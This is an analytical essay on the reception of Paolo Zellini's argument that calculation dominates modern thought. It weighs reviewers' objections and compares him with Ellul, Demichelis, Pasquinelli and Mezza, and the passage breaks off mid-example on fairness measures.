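# Reception and criticism of Paolo Zellini's thesis on algorithmic power

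## What Zellini argues about numbers, algorithms and power

Paolo Zellini, born in Trieste in 1946, is an Italian mathematician and essayist who argues that calculation has become the measure of what counts as real and now dominates modern thought. He makes this criticism as a specialist in computation. He has taught numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate answers and control their errors, at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, and has co-written a technical book on fast algorithms for numerical computing. The Milan publisher Adelphi has published most of his essays. The bookseller laFeltrinelli's page for *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men* says the essays' declared inspiration is Elémire Zolla, an Italian scholar of mysticism, which partly explains why they mention gods and sacrifices so often.

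Four of the Adelphi books carry the argument. *La matematica degli dèi e gli algoritmi degli uomini* appeared in October 2016, and readers of English know it as *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men*. *La dittatura del calcolo* (The Dictatorship of Calculation) followed in 2018, *Discreto e continuo* (Discrete and Continuous) in 2022 and *Il teorema di Pitagora* (Pythagoras' Theorem) in 2023. Taken together, they rest on three premises:

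1. Numbers are real so far as someone can calculate them. The 2016 book supports this premise, and *Discreto e continuo* extends it to the continuous line.
2. A continuous history joins the altar building of Vedic India and the mathematics of Greece to modern algorithms. The support comes from the same two books.
3. Calculation has lost sight of those origins and now governs thought and public life. *Il teorema di Pitagora* supports the part about lost origins, *La dittatura del calcolo* the part about government.

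Premise 3, the thesis on power, is the one that brought Zellini into arguments about digital technology. Throughout, "algorithm" means a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into a result. An algorithm in this sense, such as a rule for laying bricks, need not involve a computer or a large collection of data.

### Numbers that exist because a procedure reaches them

The synopsis of Zellini's 2016 book on Il Libraio, an Italian book site, opens with the old question of whether the mind invents numbers or discovers something already in the world, followed by a restatement of it as what kind of reality we should grant to numbers. Zellini answers that a number's reality comes from its calculability, meaning that some procedure can produce the number to any required precision.

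The square root of 2 can never be written out in full, but a rule can approximate it. No fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2, and the decimals of the root go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern. One rule is to guess a value x and average it with 2/x. Since x and 2/x multiply to 2, one is too large and the other too small, unless the guess was perfect, and their average is a better guess. Starting from 3/2, the average of 3/2 and 4/3 is 17/12, and the average of 17/12 and 24/17 is 577/408.

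The squares of these guesses exceed 2 by 1/4, then 1/144, then 1/166464. One more round gives 665857/470832, whose square is too large by less than five parts in a trillion. The rule can bring the error below any positive limit in a finite number of rounds. Under premise 1, this is enough for the square root of 2 to be real.

Speed matters as well. A reader commenting on Il Libraio's page chose as the book's most representative line a sentence that makes both "algorithmic constructability and efficiency" requirements for an ontology of numbers, that is, for an account of which numbers exist. Repeatedly halving an interval that contains the root would, in principle, produce a thousand correct decimals, but it would take more than 3,300 steps. The averaging rule needs about ten, because each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Making efficiency a condition of existence is bolder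 than requiring only a procedure, because efficiency comes in degrees, while most accounts treat existence as all or nothing.

Premise 1 has a drawback even without that addition. Read strictly, it implies that almost none of the numbers corresponding to points on a line exist. An algorithm is a finite text, so one could in principle arrange all algorithms in a single endless list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain all the points on a line, so almost every point corresponds to a number that no algorithm can produce.

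Zellini faces this difficulty in *Discreto e continuo*. Donghi's (2022) review, also titled *Discreto e continuo*, describes the book as the history of an error: people have always put the continuous first and thought of separate, countable things as pieces cut out of it. Zellini reverses the order. He argues that we only really know the discrete, and that mathematicians define and build the continuous by calculating with the discrete, much as the fractions above close in on a root they never reach. But he keeps the continuum as something obscure and unknowable that thought can't do without. This is a concession, because if thinking needs an object that calculation can only approach, then calculability can't fully determine what we must take to be real.

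### From the fire altar to Newton's method

The fraction 577/408 follows from a rule in the Śulba Sūtras, Sanskrit manuals for laying out altars with cords and pegs, which scholars usually date to between about 800 and 200 BC. To find the side of a square with twice the area of a given square, one adds to the given side a third of itself and a quarter of that third, then subtracts a thirty-fourth of that quarter. For a side of length 1, this gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/12 − 1/408 = 577/408.

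The great altar of Agni, the god of fire, had to grow from one performance of the rite to the next while keeping its shape. Il Libraio's synopsis frames this as the general problem of how something can increase in size and still remain the same, and compares it with the question of what keeps its identity through a metamorphosis. For the builders, the altar's geometry also had a religious purpose, which was to put Prajapati, the lord of creation, back together. In the myth, as Donghi retells it from Zellini, seven seers merge to form Prajapati, and the sacrifice of creation then breaks up his unity.

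A drawing shows why the Indian rule and the averaging rule agree. A square with side 17/12 has an area 1/144 larger than 2. The surplus can be removed by shaving a thin strip off each of two neighbouring sides. Each strip is 17/12 long and the pair must have a total area of 1/144, so each must be 1/408 wide. This leaves a square with side 577/408. The strips overlap in a corner square with side 1/408, which the calculation counts twice, so the remaining area is still too large by the area of that corner, 1/166464.

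Greek mathematicians called the L-shaped border a gnomon, and Zellini used the word as the title of a 1999 book. Numerical analysts get the same correction from Newton's method, a general way to solve equations by successive approximation. For the equation x² = 2, the method becomes the averaging rule.

So premise 2 has some support, though less than the phrase "continuous history" suggests. The Śulba Sūtras state the rule without deriving it, and the strips are a modern reconstruction of how someone may have found it. Two procedures that yield the same fraction share a mathematical structure, but that doesn't show that anyone passed the procedure from India to Greece, or from either to Newton. Donghi writes cautiously that Zellini traces geometric progressions in the Vedic ritual "comparable" to those found elsewhere. If the claim is that the same problem and the same kind of solution recur,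 the example supports it well, but a claim of descent would need documentary evidence.

### How the algorithm became a standard of certainty

An episode between the age of the altar and that of the computer gave the algorithm a standing it had never had before. During the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano, Richard Dedekind and Cantor worked out a definition of continuity that no longer depended on the intuition of time or motion. Its later versions used infinite collections of numbers instead. Mathematicians were confident in this period, and Dedekind wrote to a colleague in 1888 that they were of divine race and had the power to create. When David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of his generation, presented his list of open problems at the Paris congress of 1900, Zellini describes the mood as almost that of the divine coming down to earth.

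Infinite collections then led to a contradiction. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, and asked whether it is a member of itself. Either answer implies its opposite. The reasoning behind the new account of continuity seemed to permit such a collection, so mathematicians could no longer be sure which of their arguments were safe. Historians call this the crisis in the foundations of mathematics.

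The rival solutions had little in common except their reliance on finite procedures. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer would accept a mathematical object only if someone could construct it. Hilbert wanted to keep the infinite collections. He planned to write proofs as strings of symbols that could be checked mechanically, and then to show by finite reasoning alone that no string would ever end in a contradiction. Nobody on either side doubted the single steps that a person can carry out and check.

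In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's plan could not succeed. He proved that any consistent formal system with clearly stated rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved and can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians remained interested in mechanical procedures, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined exactly what such a procedure is. Turing's paper was primarily about numbers. He called a number computable if a machine following fixed rules could write out its decimals, which is very nearly what Zellini means by calculability.

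Mathematicians had looked for certainty in objects, such as the line or the infinite set, but eventually found it in procedures. This shift is the historical link between premise 1 and premise 3, since a procedure that establishes truth in mathematics can more easily gain authority elsewhere. But the new standard also had limits. Church and Turing introduced their definitions of computability to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable.

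### What a machine does to an exact procedure

A more everyday limit comes from Zellini's own field. The averaging rule is exact on paper, but a computer stores each value with a limited number of digits, which causes a small rounding error. This error is often harmless. If a program stored 17/12 as 1.4, the next average would still be within one part in ten thousand of the square root of 2, because each round corrects the errors of the previous one.

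Other problems magnify the slip. The following pair of equations is an illustration of the kind that textbooks use, and not Zellini's own:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so y is 1 and x is 1. If the 2.0001 on the right becomes 2.0002, the subtraction gives 0.0001y = 0.0002, and the solution is x = 0, y = 2. Changing a single number by one part in twenty thousand has reduced x to zero and doubled y. On a graph, the two equations are almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. A machine that kept only four digits would store both equations as x + y = 2 and find no single answer.

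Suppose the figure on the right is a measurement, and x is the amount of some ingredient in a mixture. Measuring to one part in twenty thousand takes special equipment, so ordinary measurements can't distinguish a mixture with equal parts from one that lacks the ingredient. The program will print an answer anyway, with as many decimals as one likes. Substituting an answer back into the original equations doesn't reliably expose the error either. With x = 0 and y = 2, the first equation holds exactly and the second is off by only 0.0001, so a small discrepancy doesn't show that the answer is nearly right.

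Anyone who relies on a computed answer therefore also needs to know how much it would change if the inputs changed slightly. Numerical analysts can estimate this sensitivity, and good software reports it, but the answer alone doesn't show it. This supports Zellini's thesis on power by giving him a professional's reason to distrust people who treat outputs as verdicts. But the best-informed criticism of calculation comes from more calculation, which is slightly at odds with any suggestion that calculation itself is the problem.

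### Lost origins and the despotism of instructions

The part of premise 3 about forgetting is easier to document. According to the description on Libreria Coletti's page for *Il teorema di Pitagora*, modern calculation has been deliberately stripped of the religious and philosophical motives that marked its origin. It has thereby lost a "wider sphere of exactness", together with the ideal world that the German mathematician Hermann Weyl saw as its heart.

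The altar may illustrate a wider kind of exactness. Its builders wanted the right length because a god's body had to be made whole again, whereas a program carries about sixteen digits because that is what the standard format holds. Donghi reports that in *Discreto e continuo* Zellini follows Weyl in holding that the sources of our concepts lie in deeper layers, and that we understand what we have achieved only by going back to them. Zellini therefore proposes that people who explain a scientific truth should recover the motives it began with, including its mythical background where it has one. This is a mild remedy, since it doesn't require anyone to calculate less.

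Zellini uses the phrase "dictatorship of calculation" for a condition in which calculation determines what counts as knowledge and as a reason to act. His 2016 book already hinted at this idea. In a *Spectator* review, excerpted by the bookseller Abbey's, the historian Michael Barany credits the book with recognising the power of numbers to make realities as "a defining feature of the modern condition". The 2018 book goes further and identifies the source of that power. The journalist Michele Mezza quotes its key sentence in *La potenza di calcolo come scontro fra calcolanti e calcolati* (2023), an essay on who controls computing power: "the virtually despotic character of algorithms lies in their prescriptive structure".

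The sentence is narrower than the book's title. Each line of an algorithm is an instruction, such as divide, average or repeat, and whoever carries it out makes no judgments, which also makes the result dependable. A clerk who calculates the square root of 2 by the averaging rule obeys it completely, but no one would call that tyranny. When the last instruction concerns a person, as in a bank's rule to refuse loans to applicants who score below a fixed number, the obedience is the same, but someone other than the person following the rule bears the result. The Italian *virtualmente*, translated here as "virtually", can mean "potentially" as well as "practically". If it means "potentially", the form of an algorithm makes despotism possible, but whether it occurs depends on circumstances.

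On either reading, the sentence places the despotism in the algorithm's structure, with no mention of a company, owner or state. Mezza quotes it for that reason, to support his own remark that calculation is authoritarian by nature, regardless of who owns it.

Neither the sentence nor premises 1 and 2 establish that instructions that bind whoever executes them also bind a society. Someone may believe that numbers owe their reality to procedures, and that those procedures go back to the fire altar, and still treat a computed answer as advice. To conclude that there is a dictatorship, Zellini also needs a claim about institutions, namely that the people who receive the answer have lost the authority to refuse it, or at least the habit of refusing it.

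## What reviewers accepted and what they rejected

Zellini's English-language reviewers paid little attention to the missing claim about institutions because the book they read barely raises it. They reviewed *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men*, Simon Carnell and Erica Segre's 2020 translation of his 2016 book. None of them mentions *La dittatura del calcolo*, which had come out two years before the translation. Donghi, writing in Italian, reviewed *Discreto e continuo*. Searches found no accessible reviews of *La dittatura del calcolo*, and no accessible professional reviews of any Zellini book in Spanish, French or Romanian, though some may exist.

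### Premise 1: which numbers, and which calculations

Readers of Zellini's *La matematica degli dèi e gli algoritmi degli uomini* (2016) disagree about what he takes numbers to be. Andrew Davison (2021), a Cambridge theologian writing in the *Church Times*, sees in the title a contrast between eternal truths that people discover and procedures that they make up. He thinks Zellini settles for a more modest view, that reality belongs most properly to the numbers someone could calculate. On Goodreads, the user BlackOxford instead finds a religion in the book, with mathematics as a force that fills the universe and the algorithm as its creed. Danny Crews, who read the book in Italian, replies there that such critics neglect the final chapters, where Zellini moves away from Pythagoras and Plato. Davison and Crews have the better reading, because Zellini wouldn't need calculability to make numbers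 real if they existed regardless of any thinker or procedure.

In *Times Higher Education*, Tony Mann (2020), who directs the Maths Centre at the University of Greenwich, makes the most precise objection to the premise. He points out that Zellini concentrates on the kind of numerical computation that scientists and engineers use in traditional mathematical models, which leaves out large areas of modern mathematics. Not all calculations involve rounding errors, and some of the things mathematicians study aren't numbers.

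A program can calculate exactly with the square root of 2 by storing it as a symbol whose square is 2, without any decimals. It works out (3 + 2√2)(3 − 2√2) as 9 − 8, which is 1. A program that replaces the root with 1.414 multiplies 5.828 by 0.172 and gets about 1.0024.

This half of Mann's objection is consistent with premise 1, since a procedure without error reaches any required precision. But it limits how far rounding error can support the thesis on power. If a bank refuses an applicant by comparing a whole-number score with a whole-number threshold, the comparison involves no rounding error, so any injustice in the refusal must have another cause.

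Mann's other example is the Monster group, a system of about 8 × 10⁵³ operations that can be combined and undone. It is the largest of the 26 exceptional building blocks of finite symmetry. Specialists regard it as real, and Mann asks what kind of existence it has. Premise 1 does not help answer this, because the Monster has no decimals and so there is nothing to approximate.

Zellini could widen the premise to cover any object that a procedure can handle. That could include the Monster, since mathematicians can write each of its operations as a square table of zeros and ones with 196,882 rows, and combine two operations by a mechanical rule. But he would then have to say which calculation counts, because a computer can combine two operations but would need more than 10³⁷ years to list them all at a billion a second. The objection therefore limits premise 1 to numbers, and defeats it only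 if Zellini means to account for everything that mathematicians treat as real. BlackOxford quotes a sentence in which Zellini refers to "mathematical entities" in general, but takes the phrase to mean numbers.

Mann also asks whether something still deserves to be called a number if even an approximate value would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Crews mentions a related case from the book: decimals in which the runs of zeros grow so fast that, on his account of Zellini, nobody can represent the number effectively. The best-known example, Joseph Liouville's number, has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (1, 1 × 2, 1 × 2 × 3, ...) and a 0 everywhere else.

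A machine that keeps sixteen digits stores Liouville's number as 0.110001 and loses every later 1. Writing out the decimals up to the twenty-sixth 1, at a billion digits a second, would take almost as long as the universe has existed. But the rule for producing the digits is simple, and the first six already give the value correctly to 23 places, so Liouville's number easily passes the test of calculability. If Zellini excludes it, he is using a second, stricter test of whether anyone can write the number down in full, and the square root of 2 would have trouble passing that test too.

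Mann thinks the book perhaps leaves readers with more questions than answers, and he means this as praise. That is reasonable praise for an essay on what numbers are, but open questions are less helpful to someone who wants to build a theory of modern power on the answer.

Such a theory may not need premise 1 anyway. Barany (2020), in *Let’s leave philosophers to puzzle over the reality of numbers*, remarks that it makes no difference to anyone's life whether the figures in a bank account are "really real", so long as they work. If he is right, a borrower who is refused a loan gains nothing by learning that the reality of the number behind the decision is philosophically doubtful.

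Barany does accept Zellini's separate claim that, in the cases that matter most to philosophy, people used numbers to give reality to the things they counted. This reverses the usual assumption that numbers get their reality from the things they count, so that two apples come before the number two. Zellini uses calculability to explain why a number is real, whereas this reversal concerns what people can bring about with one. Barany calls it a creative shift in perspective, and it is the part of the book that he later connects with the present day.

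### Premise 2: the choice of sources

Mann and Barany came away from the same history with opposite impressions. Mann admires Zellini's knowledge of classical sources and of genuine Vedic mathematics, which he distinguishes from the arithmetic shortcuts that now go by that name. He also enjoys the connections with later work, which he judges by whether the mathematics matches. It does match in the connection between enlarging an altar and differential calculus. If the side s of a cube grows by a small amount h, its volume grows by roughly 3s²h, the volume of three thin slabs laid on three of its faces, and 3s² is what calculus calls the rate of change.

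Barany, a historian, asks how Zellini chose his evidence. According to Barany, Zellini sets aside most of the counting people have ever done and keeps philosophical texts about divine and natural existence. Such texts do present numbers as a source of reality, often through a god, so the reversal follows from Zellini's choice of texts.

The endnotes strengthen Barany's suspicion. They combine standard works in the philosophy of mathematics and dated studies of the ancient world with Heidegger, Nietzsche and long mathematical digressions. The French philosopher Simone Weil appears regularly and cryptically, but the other figures are mostly "old and dead white men". Barany thinks Zellini ignores nearly everything that scholars have learned in recent decades about the cultural history of numbers, calculation and algorithms. He says many of the historical claims are simply incorrect if taken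 at face value. He sees the basic error as assuming that the sources an author happens to know are representative of the subject.

The charge of incorrect history is the most serious of these and the hardest to assess. Barany gives no example in his short review, so a reader can't tell whether the errors affect the altar rules or only minor details.

The charge of selection is easier to check, and it is correct. Officials and merchants have counted grain, livestock and taxpayers since the earliest written records, so a cultural history of numbers that concentrates on philosophers and priests leaves out most of its subject. The omission is also odd, because those records would have supported Zellini's argument. If a tax register lists a household as owing six measures of grain, the household owes six measures, even after a bad harvest. This fits his reversal very well, because the entry creates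 the debt. It also provides a link to government that altars don't, because an official enforces the debt.

Donghi, unlike Barany, defends tracing concepts to their origins, although he was reviewing *Discreto e continuo* and doesn't mention Barany. Donghi begins with a remark that Hilbert attributed to an older French mathematician, that a theory isn't perfect until one can explain it clearly to the first person one meets in the street. Zellini doubts that plain wording can achieve this, because advanced mathematics requires a long apprenticeship. He therefore proposes recovering a theory's original motives, since its beginning is usually easier to understand. Donghi agrees, and would like compulsory schooling to include more history and philosophy of science.

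Donghi's argument is a good reply to anyone who considers the history decorative, but Barany wants the book to have more history, and more accurate history. The argument makes that complaint more pressing, because if people understand a concept by going back to its origin, they will misunderstand it when they are given the wrong origin.

Donghi helps Zellini more by describing *Discreto e continuo* as an essay in the history of ideas, a genre in which an author may follow one notion through a few thinkers without claiming that they represent their age. The 2016 book might have had a gentler reception under the same description. Its English subtitle, *A Cultural History*, has no counterpart in the Italian title, and Barany objects partly because the book doesn't live up to that subtitle. A different label would somewhat weaken the charge of selectivity, but it wouldn't excuse factual errors.

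A historian of ideas also needs a way to tell close parallels from loose ones, and Donghi's review contains both. Plato reaches a definition by repeatedly dividing a topic in two, which is close to the method of finding the square root of 2 by repeatedly halving an interval. Donghi also reports the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's suggestion that the *Iliad* uses repetitive formulas in a geometric style and tends to present the human body as separate pieces set side by side. This second resemblance is mostly one of imagery. Homer's duels don't involve approximation, and it's hard to see what evidence would count against the comparison.

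Donghi admits that readers without specialist training will struggle to understand *Discreto e continuo* fully. This is awkward because, by Donghi's own account, Weyl thought that going back to the origins would work even without such training.

Readers of the 2016 book had similar trouble, though not always with the mathematics. On Goodreads, where 226 ratings average about 3.1 out of 5, the Italian reader Maurizio Codogno says he got lost among the Greek authors and the Vedic fragments. He felt at home only from chapter 16, when Zellini turns to the complexity and efficiency of algorithms. Codogno isn't a typical reader, because he had attended a few of Zellini's university lectures on that subject. Víctor Cid, writing in Spanish, says that enjoying the book fully requires a very solid grounding in mathematics, but he finds it well explained.

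Cristi Cioriia, a Romanian reader, considers most of the book too difficult for the general public but thinks teachers could use it to introduce irrational numbers or limits to pupils who wonder what they are for. This is much how Zellini wants the origins of concepts to be used, and a teacher would have to explain the material.

### Premise 3: a timely idea without a demonstration

The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer (2020) finds the 2016 book elegant but frustrating. The reviewer grants that the algorithm grew out of the crisis in foundations and proved useful in the digital revolution, but says Zellini doesn't show that any of this influenced wider culture or history. In the reviewer's view, Zellini at most shows where mathematical and philosophical concepts meet, as when Brouwer describes human thought as a sequence in time, somewhat like a calculation that repeats the same step. The reviewer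 expects most readers to doubt that this amounts to cultural history.

Barany is much warmer about the idea itself. He thinks the reversal of numbers and things is timely for societies that run on data. Organisations collect data from a tiny but growing fraction of people's experience and use algorithms to turn them into analyses, predictions and actions. The results create new realities, which can override the lives they are supposed to represent.

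Suppose a bank scores applicants only on how they repaid earlier loans. A woman who has paid her rent on time for twenty years but has never borrowed gets a low score, so the bank turns her down. When she applies again, she still has no loan history, so her score is still low. The bank meant the score to describe her record, but its own decision has now shaped that record.

Barany argues that Zellini mistook a collection of familiar texts for the history of counting. He notes the irony that an organisation makes the same error when it mistakes its data for the whole of someone's life.

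Barany's praise and the criticism in *Publishers Weekly* are compatible, because an idea can be timely before anyone has shown that it is true. The discussion of data-driven societies is largely Barany's own. He finds in Zellini a closing reference to populations, economics and nuclear fission, and a recognition that the power of numbers goes back to antiquity. Neither is the documented effect that *Publishers Weekly* wanted. Barany's praise also doesn't cover the 2018 sentence about the despotic structure of algorithms. He describes algorithms as making realities that override people's experience, but he doesn't trace this to the prescriptive form of their instructions.

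Davison's complaint helps to explain why reviewers could take such different things from the same pages. He finds promising leads in the 2016 book but no overall project that unfolds as he reads, and he says the book "simply stops dead" instead of reaching a conclusion. He also finds it hard going, although he says he knows quite a lot of mathematics.

Emre Sevinç, another Goodreads reader, writes that at the end of the book Zellini brings in the German mathematician Oskar Perron, alludes to PageRank (the method on which Google built its search engine) without naming it, and closes a few sentences later with Perron's personal convictions. Sevinç asks what Perron has to do with PageRank.

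The answer would have helped Zellini. PageRank gives every web page a score, and each page passes its score on in equal shares to the pages it links to, so the scores depend on one another in a circle. Suppose there are three pages, and A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If each starts with a score of 1/3, then after one round A has 1/3, B has 1/6 and C has 1/2. After two rounds they have 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and with further rounds the scores settle at 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Perron's theorem guarantees exactly one such solution under certain conditions, which Google's method meets by also giving every page a small fixed share.

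Successive approximation produces these scores, as it does the square root of 2. A search engine uses them to help decide which pages people see first, and a page that few people see will have trouble attracting the links that would raise its score. Calculation here shapes public life through a procedure from Zellini's own field. This example could have given the *Publishers Weekly* reviewer at least one of the effects they were looking for, and Davison something closer to a conclusion.

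Davison recommends three other books on algorithms. He is most enthusiastic about *Algorithms to Live By* (2017), in which Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths survey about a dozen areas of computer science and illustrate each with everyday tasks. Catherine Besteman and Hugh Gusterson's edited collection, *Life by Algorithms* (2019), contains mainly cautionary essays, while Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth are much more optimistic in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). Davison presents these last two as serious work on the ethics of the "enormous power" people have given computerised algorithms, so he shares the worry behind premise 3. But he doesn't think Zellini's book is the place to pursue it, and Barany also tells most readers to look elsewhere.

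## Who or what holds algorithmic power: Zellini beside other critics

Critics who share the worry behind premise 3 disagree about what gives algorithms their power over people. Some attribute it to a way of thinking that nobody controls, some to the organisation of work, and some to the people who own and design the systems. Zellini's sentence about the prescriptive structure of algorithms places him nearest to the first group. These critics usually write of "technique" (*tecnica* in Italian), meaning technology as a whole way of thinking and organising.

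### A way of thinking

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) published his first major book on technique in 1954. It has recently been reissued in Italy as *La società tecnologica* (The Technological Society), and the sociologist Lelio Demichelis recommends it to readers living with AI in *Jacques Ellul* (2026).

For Ellul, technique includes management, marketing, schooling and propaganda as well as machines. Psychology is also a technique when a firm uses it to get the most out of its workers. His key word for the methods organisations apply to people is "adaptation". Technique grows without anyone planning it, because people combine old devices into new ones and meet each technical problem with more technique. Ellul thinks it useless to rail against capitalism, because he believes the machine, not capitalism, created the modern world.

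Demichelis gives capitalism a bigger part in his own book, *Tecno-archía*, which Costantino Cossu summarises in his review *Lelio Demichelis* (2026). In the book, technique and capitalism reinforce each other and form a single order that exists only to maintain itself and expand. The model is Taylorism, which splits factory work into small tasks and puts them back together under management's control. Demichelis believes that whole societies now run this way, isolating people and then connecting them all to one system. In his essay on Ellul, he calls AI a Taylorism of the mind, which takes over what people know and turns it into statistical correlations.

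He dates the break to the seventeenth century, when the scientific revolution gave technique a form of knowledge dominated by calculation. When he introduces Ellul, he draws the line in the same place but puts more weight on industrialisation. Zellini gives no comparable date. The altar builders he describes already followed algorithms, so what changes in his history is the status of calculation and whether people remember the motives behind it. He comes closest to a break with the crisis in the foundations of mathematics, when mathematicians turned to finite procedures for certainty. Zellini's target is also narrower than Ellul's, since Ellul counts a propaganda campaign as technique even if nobody calculates anything.

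The remedies differ more sharply. On Demichelis's reading, Ellul wants people to understand technique but doesn't ask them to give it up. In *Tecno-archía*, by contrast, Demichelis says nobody can reform the present order from within. People would have to oppose it from outside and recover a political space in which they decide things through discussion. Cossu reports that Demichelis admits he can't say who would do this. Zellini's proposal to recover the original motives of mathematics is close to Ellul's position, and Demichelis would probably regard it as one more reform from within.

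Zellini's advantage over both is that he argues from inside mathematics. Ellul compares progress to the numbers, where one can always add 1 and so has no reason to stop. But numerical analysts constantly have to decide when to stop. The averaging rule for the square root of 2 never finishes, so whoever uses it must decide how much error to accept. For the diagonal of a square with sides of one metre, 17/12 is wrong by about two and a half millimetres and 577/408 by about two thousandths of a millimetre. A carpenter can stop there because the job requires no greater accuracy, though the arithmetic could continue indefinitely.

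Demichelis ends his essay by preferring words to numbers and thinking to calculating. But knowing when to stop a calculation is a form of thinking that requires some familiarity with calculation. Ellul could answer that firms set their tolerances by what is most efficient, so the carpenter's freedom is disappearing. That may be true of firms, but it doesn't follow from the endlessness of numbers.

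### Labour and the master's eye

In *Three Thousand Years of Algorithmic Rituals* (2019), Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, begins with the fire altar, as Zellini does, and cites him. He describes an altar of thousands of bricks in the outline of a falcon. Each layer must keep the shape and area of the one below but arrange its bricks differently. Pasquinelli writes that Zellini "has discovered" that the ritual served to transmit techniques of approximation and gradual growth, comparable to the calculus of Leibniz and Newton. One note refers readers to Zellini's 2016 book for the mathematics. Another credits Zellini, the Dutch scholar Frits Staal and others with noticing that the builders' skills included Pythagoras' theorem.

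The borrowing is generous. Staal documented the ritual in Kerala in 1975, long before Zellini wrote about it. "Served to transmit" is also a claim about the ritual's purpose, which a likeness between an altar rule and Newton's method can't establish.

Zellini is interested in the religious purpose of the geometry and in what it implies about the reality of numbers. Pasquinelli accepts the symbolism but says the ritual's social function was to teach basic geometry and the construction of solid buildings. In his view, an algorithm emerges from below, when people repeat a process, divide it into steps they can perform and control, and learn to use as little space, time and energy as possible. Both writers treat efficiency as essential, but Zellini connects it to whether a number exists, while Pasquinelli connects it to the resources that work requires.

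He also argues that social routines produced numbers, and that algorithms in this sense are older than mythology, religion and especially language. The altar can't support this claim, because everything known about its rules comes from the texts and living practice of a religion. His other evidence, such as a Mesopotamian census of around 3800 BC, is better suited to a history of power. The census is the sort of official counting that Barany found missing from Zellini's work.

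Pasquinelli's book *The Eye of the Master* appeared in 2023 and in Italian in 2025. Its first chapter returns to the ritual, according to Co-Liberative Computing's *Summary The Eye of the Master*. Two reviews of the book, Isabella Consolati's *A proposito di Matteo Pasquinelli, Nell’occhio dell’algoritmo* (2026) and Lara Marziali's *The Eye of the Master* (2025), do not mention Zellini. The book may still repeat the citation, since reviewers rarely discuss footnotes.

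Pasquinelli's main argument there is that industrial machines copy an existing division of labour. An important source for him is Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, who admired a French project of the 1790s that produced mathematical tables much as a workshop produces pins. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the starting numbers, and dozens of people who needed only to add and subtract did the rest.

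Squares illustrate the trick that made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each of these differences is 2 more than the last. To find the next square without multiplying, a clerk adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to take over such additions, which were part of a job that managers had already divided into small tasks. Pietro Daniel Omodeo, in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, stresses that the division of labour gave Babbage a business plan as well as a design, because an owner who knows what each small task requires can measure and buy exactly that much labour.

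This example is awkward for Zellini because calculating with differences belongs to his own field. A French clerk and a student practising at home must follow exactly the same instructions, but only the clerk can lose a job over them, so any power here comes from the employment.

Pasquinelli extends the argument to AI through the Perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. It had a grid of 400 light sensors and produced a single yes or no. Pasquinelli describes how an operator supplied the correct answers during training while the machine adjusted its internal values until it could recognise, say, a triangle. The machine was therefore learning a human classification. He makes the same point about self-driving cars, which have to learn the traffic code and also the habits of other road users, which differ between Mumbai and Oslo. On this account,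 AI imitates the ways people cooperate, and whoever owns it can supervise them. Omodeo takes the book's title to mean that AI automates the master's supervision.

Consolati accepts much of Pasquinelli's argument but thinks it sometimes credits capitalism and its technology with too much rationalising power. She argues that governments and employers have always needed more than automatic mechanisms to hold society together, and points to the present alliance of free-market and authoritarian politics. She also doubts that knowing the social origin of a technology solves the problem of power, since people can know that origin without knowing who is going to change things. Marziali thinks the book covers the history of workers' movements too quickly. She also sees a possible weakness in its treatment of algorithms as science in the opening chapter and as technology in the rest. If she is right,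 Pasquinelli has a milder version of Zellini's difficulty in connecting the altar to the present.

### Owners, users and designers

Mezza, the journalist who quoted Zellini on despotism in 2023, had proposed a remedy in a 2018 book. Fondazione Bassetti, which hosted a discussion of the book, reproduces a description of it on its website that raises the question of who really controls algorithms. Mezza answers that their owners increasingly do. He sees less danger in the use of personal data than in the way prescriptive algorithms impose their forms on people's thinking. He isn't nostalgic, and wants cities, universities, professions and consumer groups to bargain with the global technology companies over computing power, through conflict if necessary.

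The philosopher of science Giulio Giorello wrote the preface. According to Fondazione Bassetti's summary, he describes a new idea of freedom, in which a person gains power by going from being "calculated" to "calculating".

A hypothetical case shows what such bargaining might achieve. A navigation company's program sends drivers along the quickest route, so it picks a ten-minute route past a school over a twelve-minute route on the main road. The city negotiates a three-minute penalty for the school street. The program now compares thirteen minutes with twelve and picks the main road. It is still as prescriptive and follows its instructions as blindly as before, but the children have less traffic to cross.

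Mezza's use of Zellini in 2023 is in tension with this position. If calculation is authoritarian no matter who owns it, a city that wins a say over the program only gains a share of an authoritarian power. The two positions are compatible if Mezza thinks sharing such a power is the best anyone can do, which is a common view of the state.

Designers also bargain when they create algorithms. *Gli algoritmi come costruzione sociale* (Enrico Campo, Antonio Martella and Luca Ciccarese, 2018) introduces a special issue of the sociology journal *The Lab's Quarterly* whose contributors all treat algorithms as products of social processes. Two of them, Biagio Aragona and Cristiano Felaco, interviewed algorithm designers in research centres and found them negotiating between different interests and needs. The designers had choices at every stage, and the editors conclude that algorithms have a political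 dimension.

Their best evidence comes from fairness, where mathematics makes it necessary to choose between measures. Several contributors discuss Compas, an American program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a program assesses two groups of 100 people, and that 50 in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. It flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 per cent of the flags are correct and 80 per cent of the reoffenders are flagged. The program is equally accurate for both groups on these two measures, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 20 per cent, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent.

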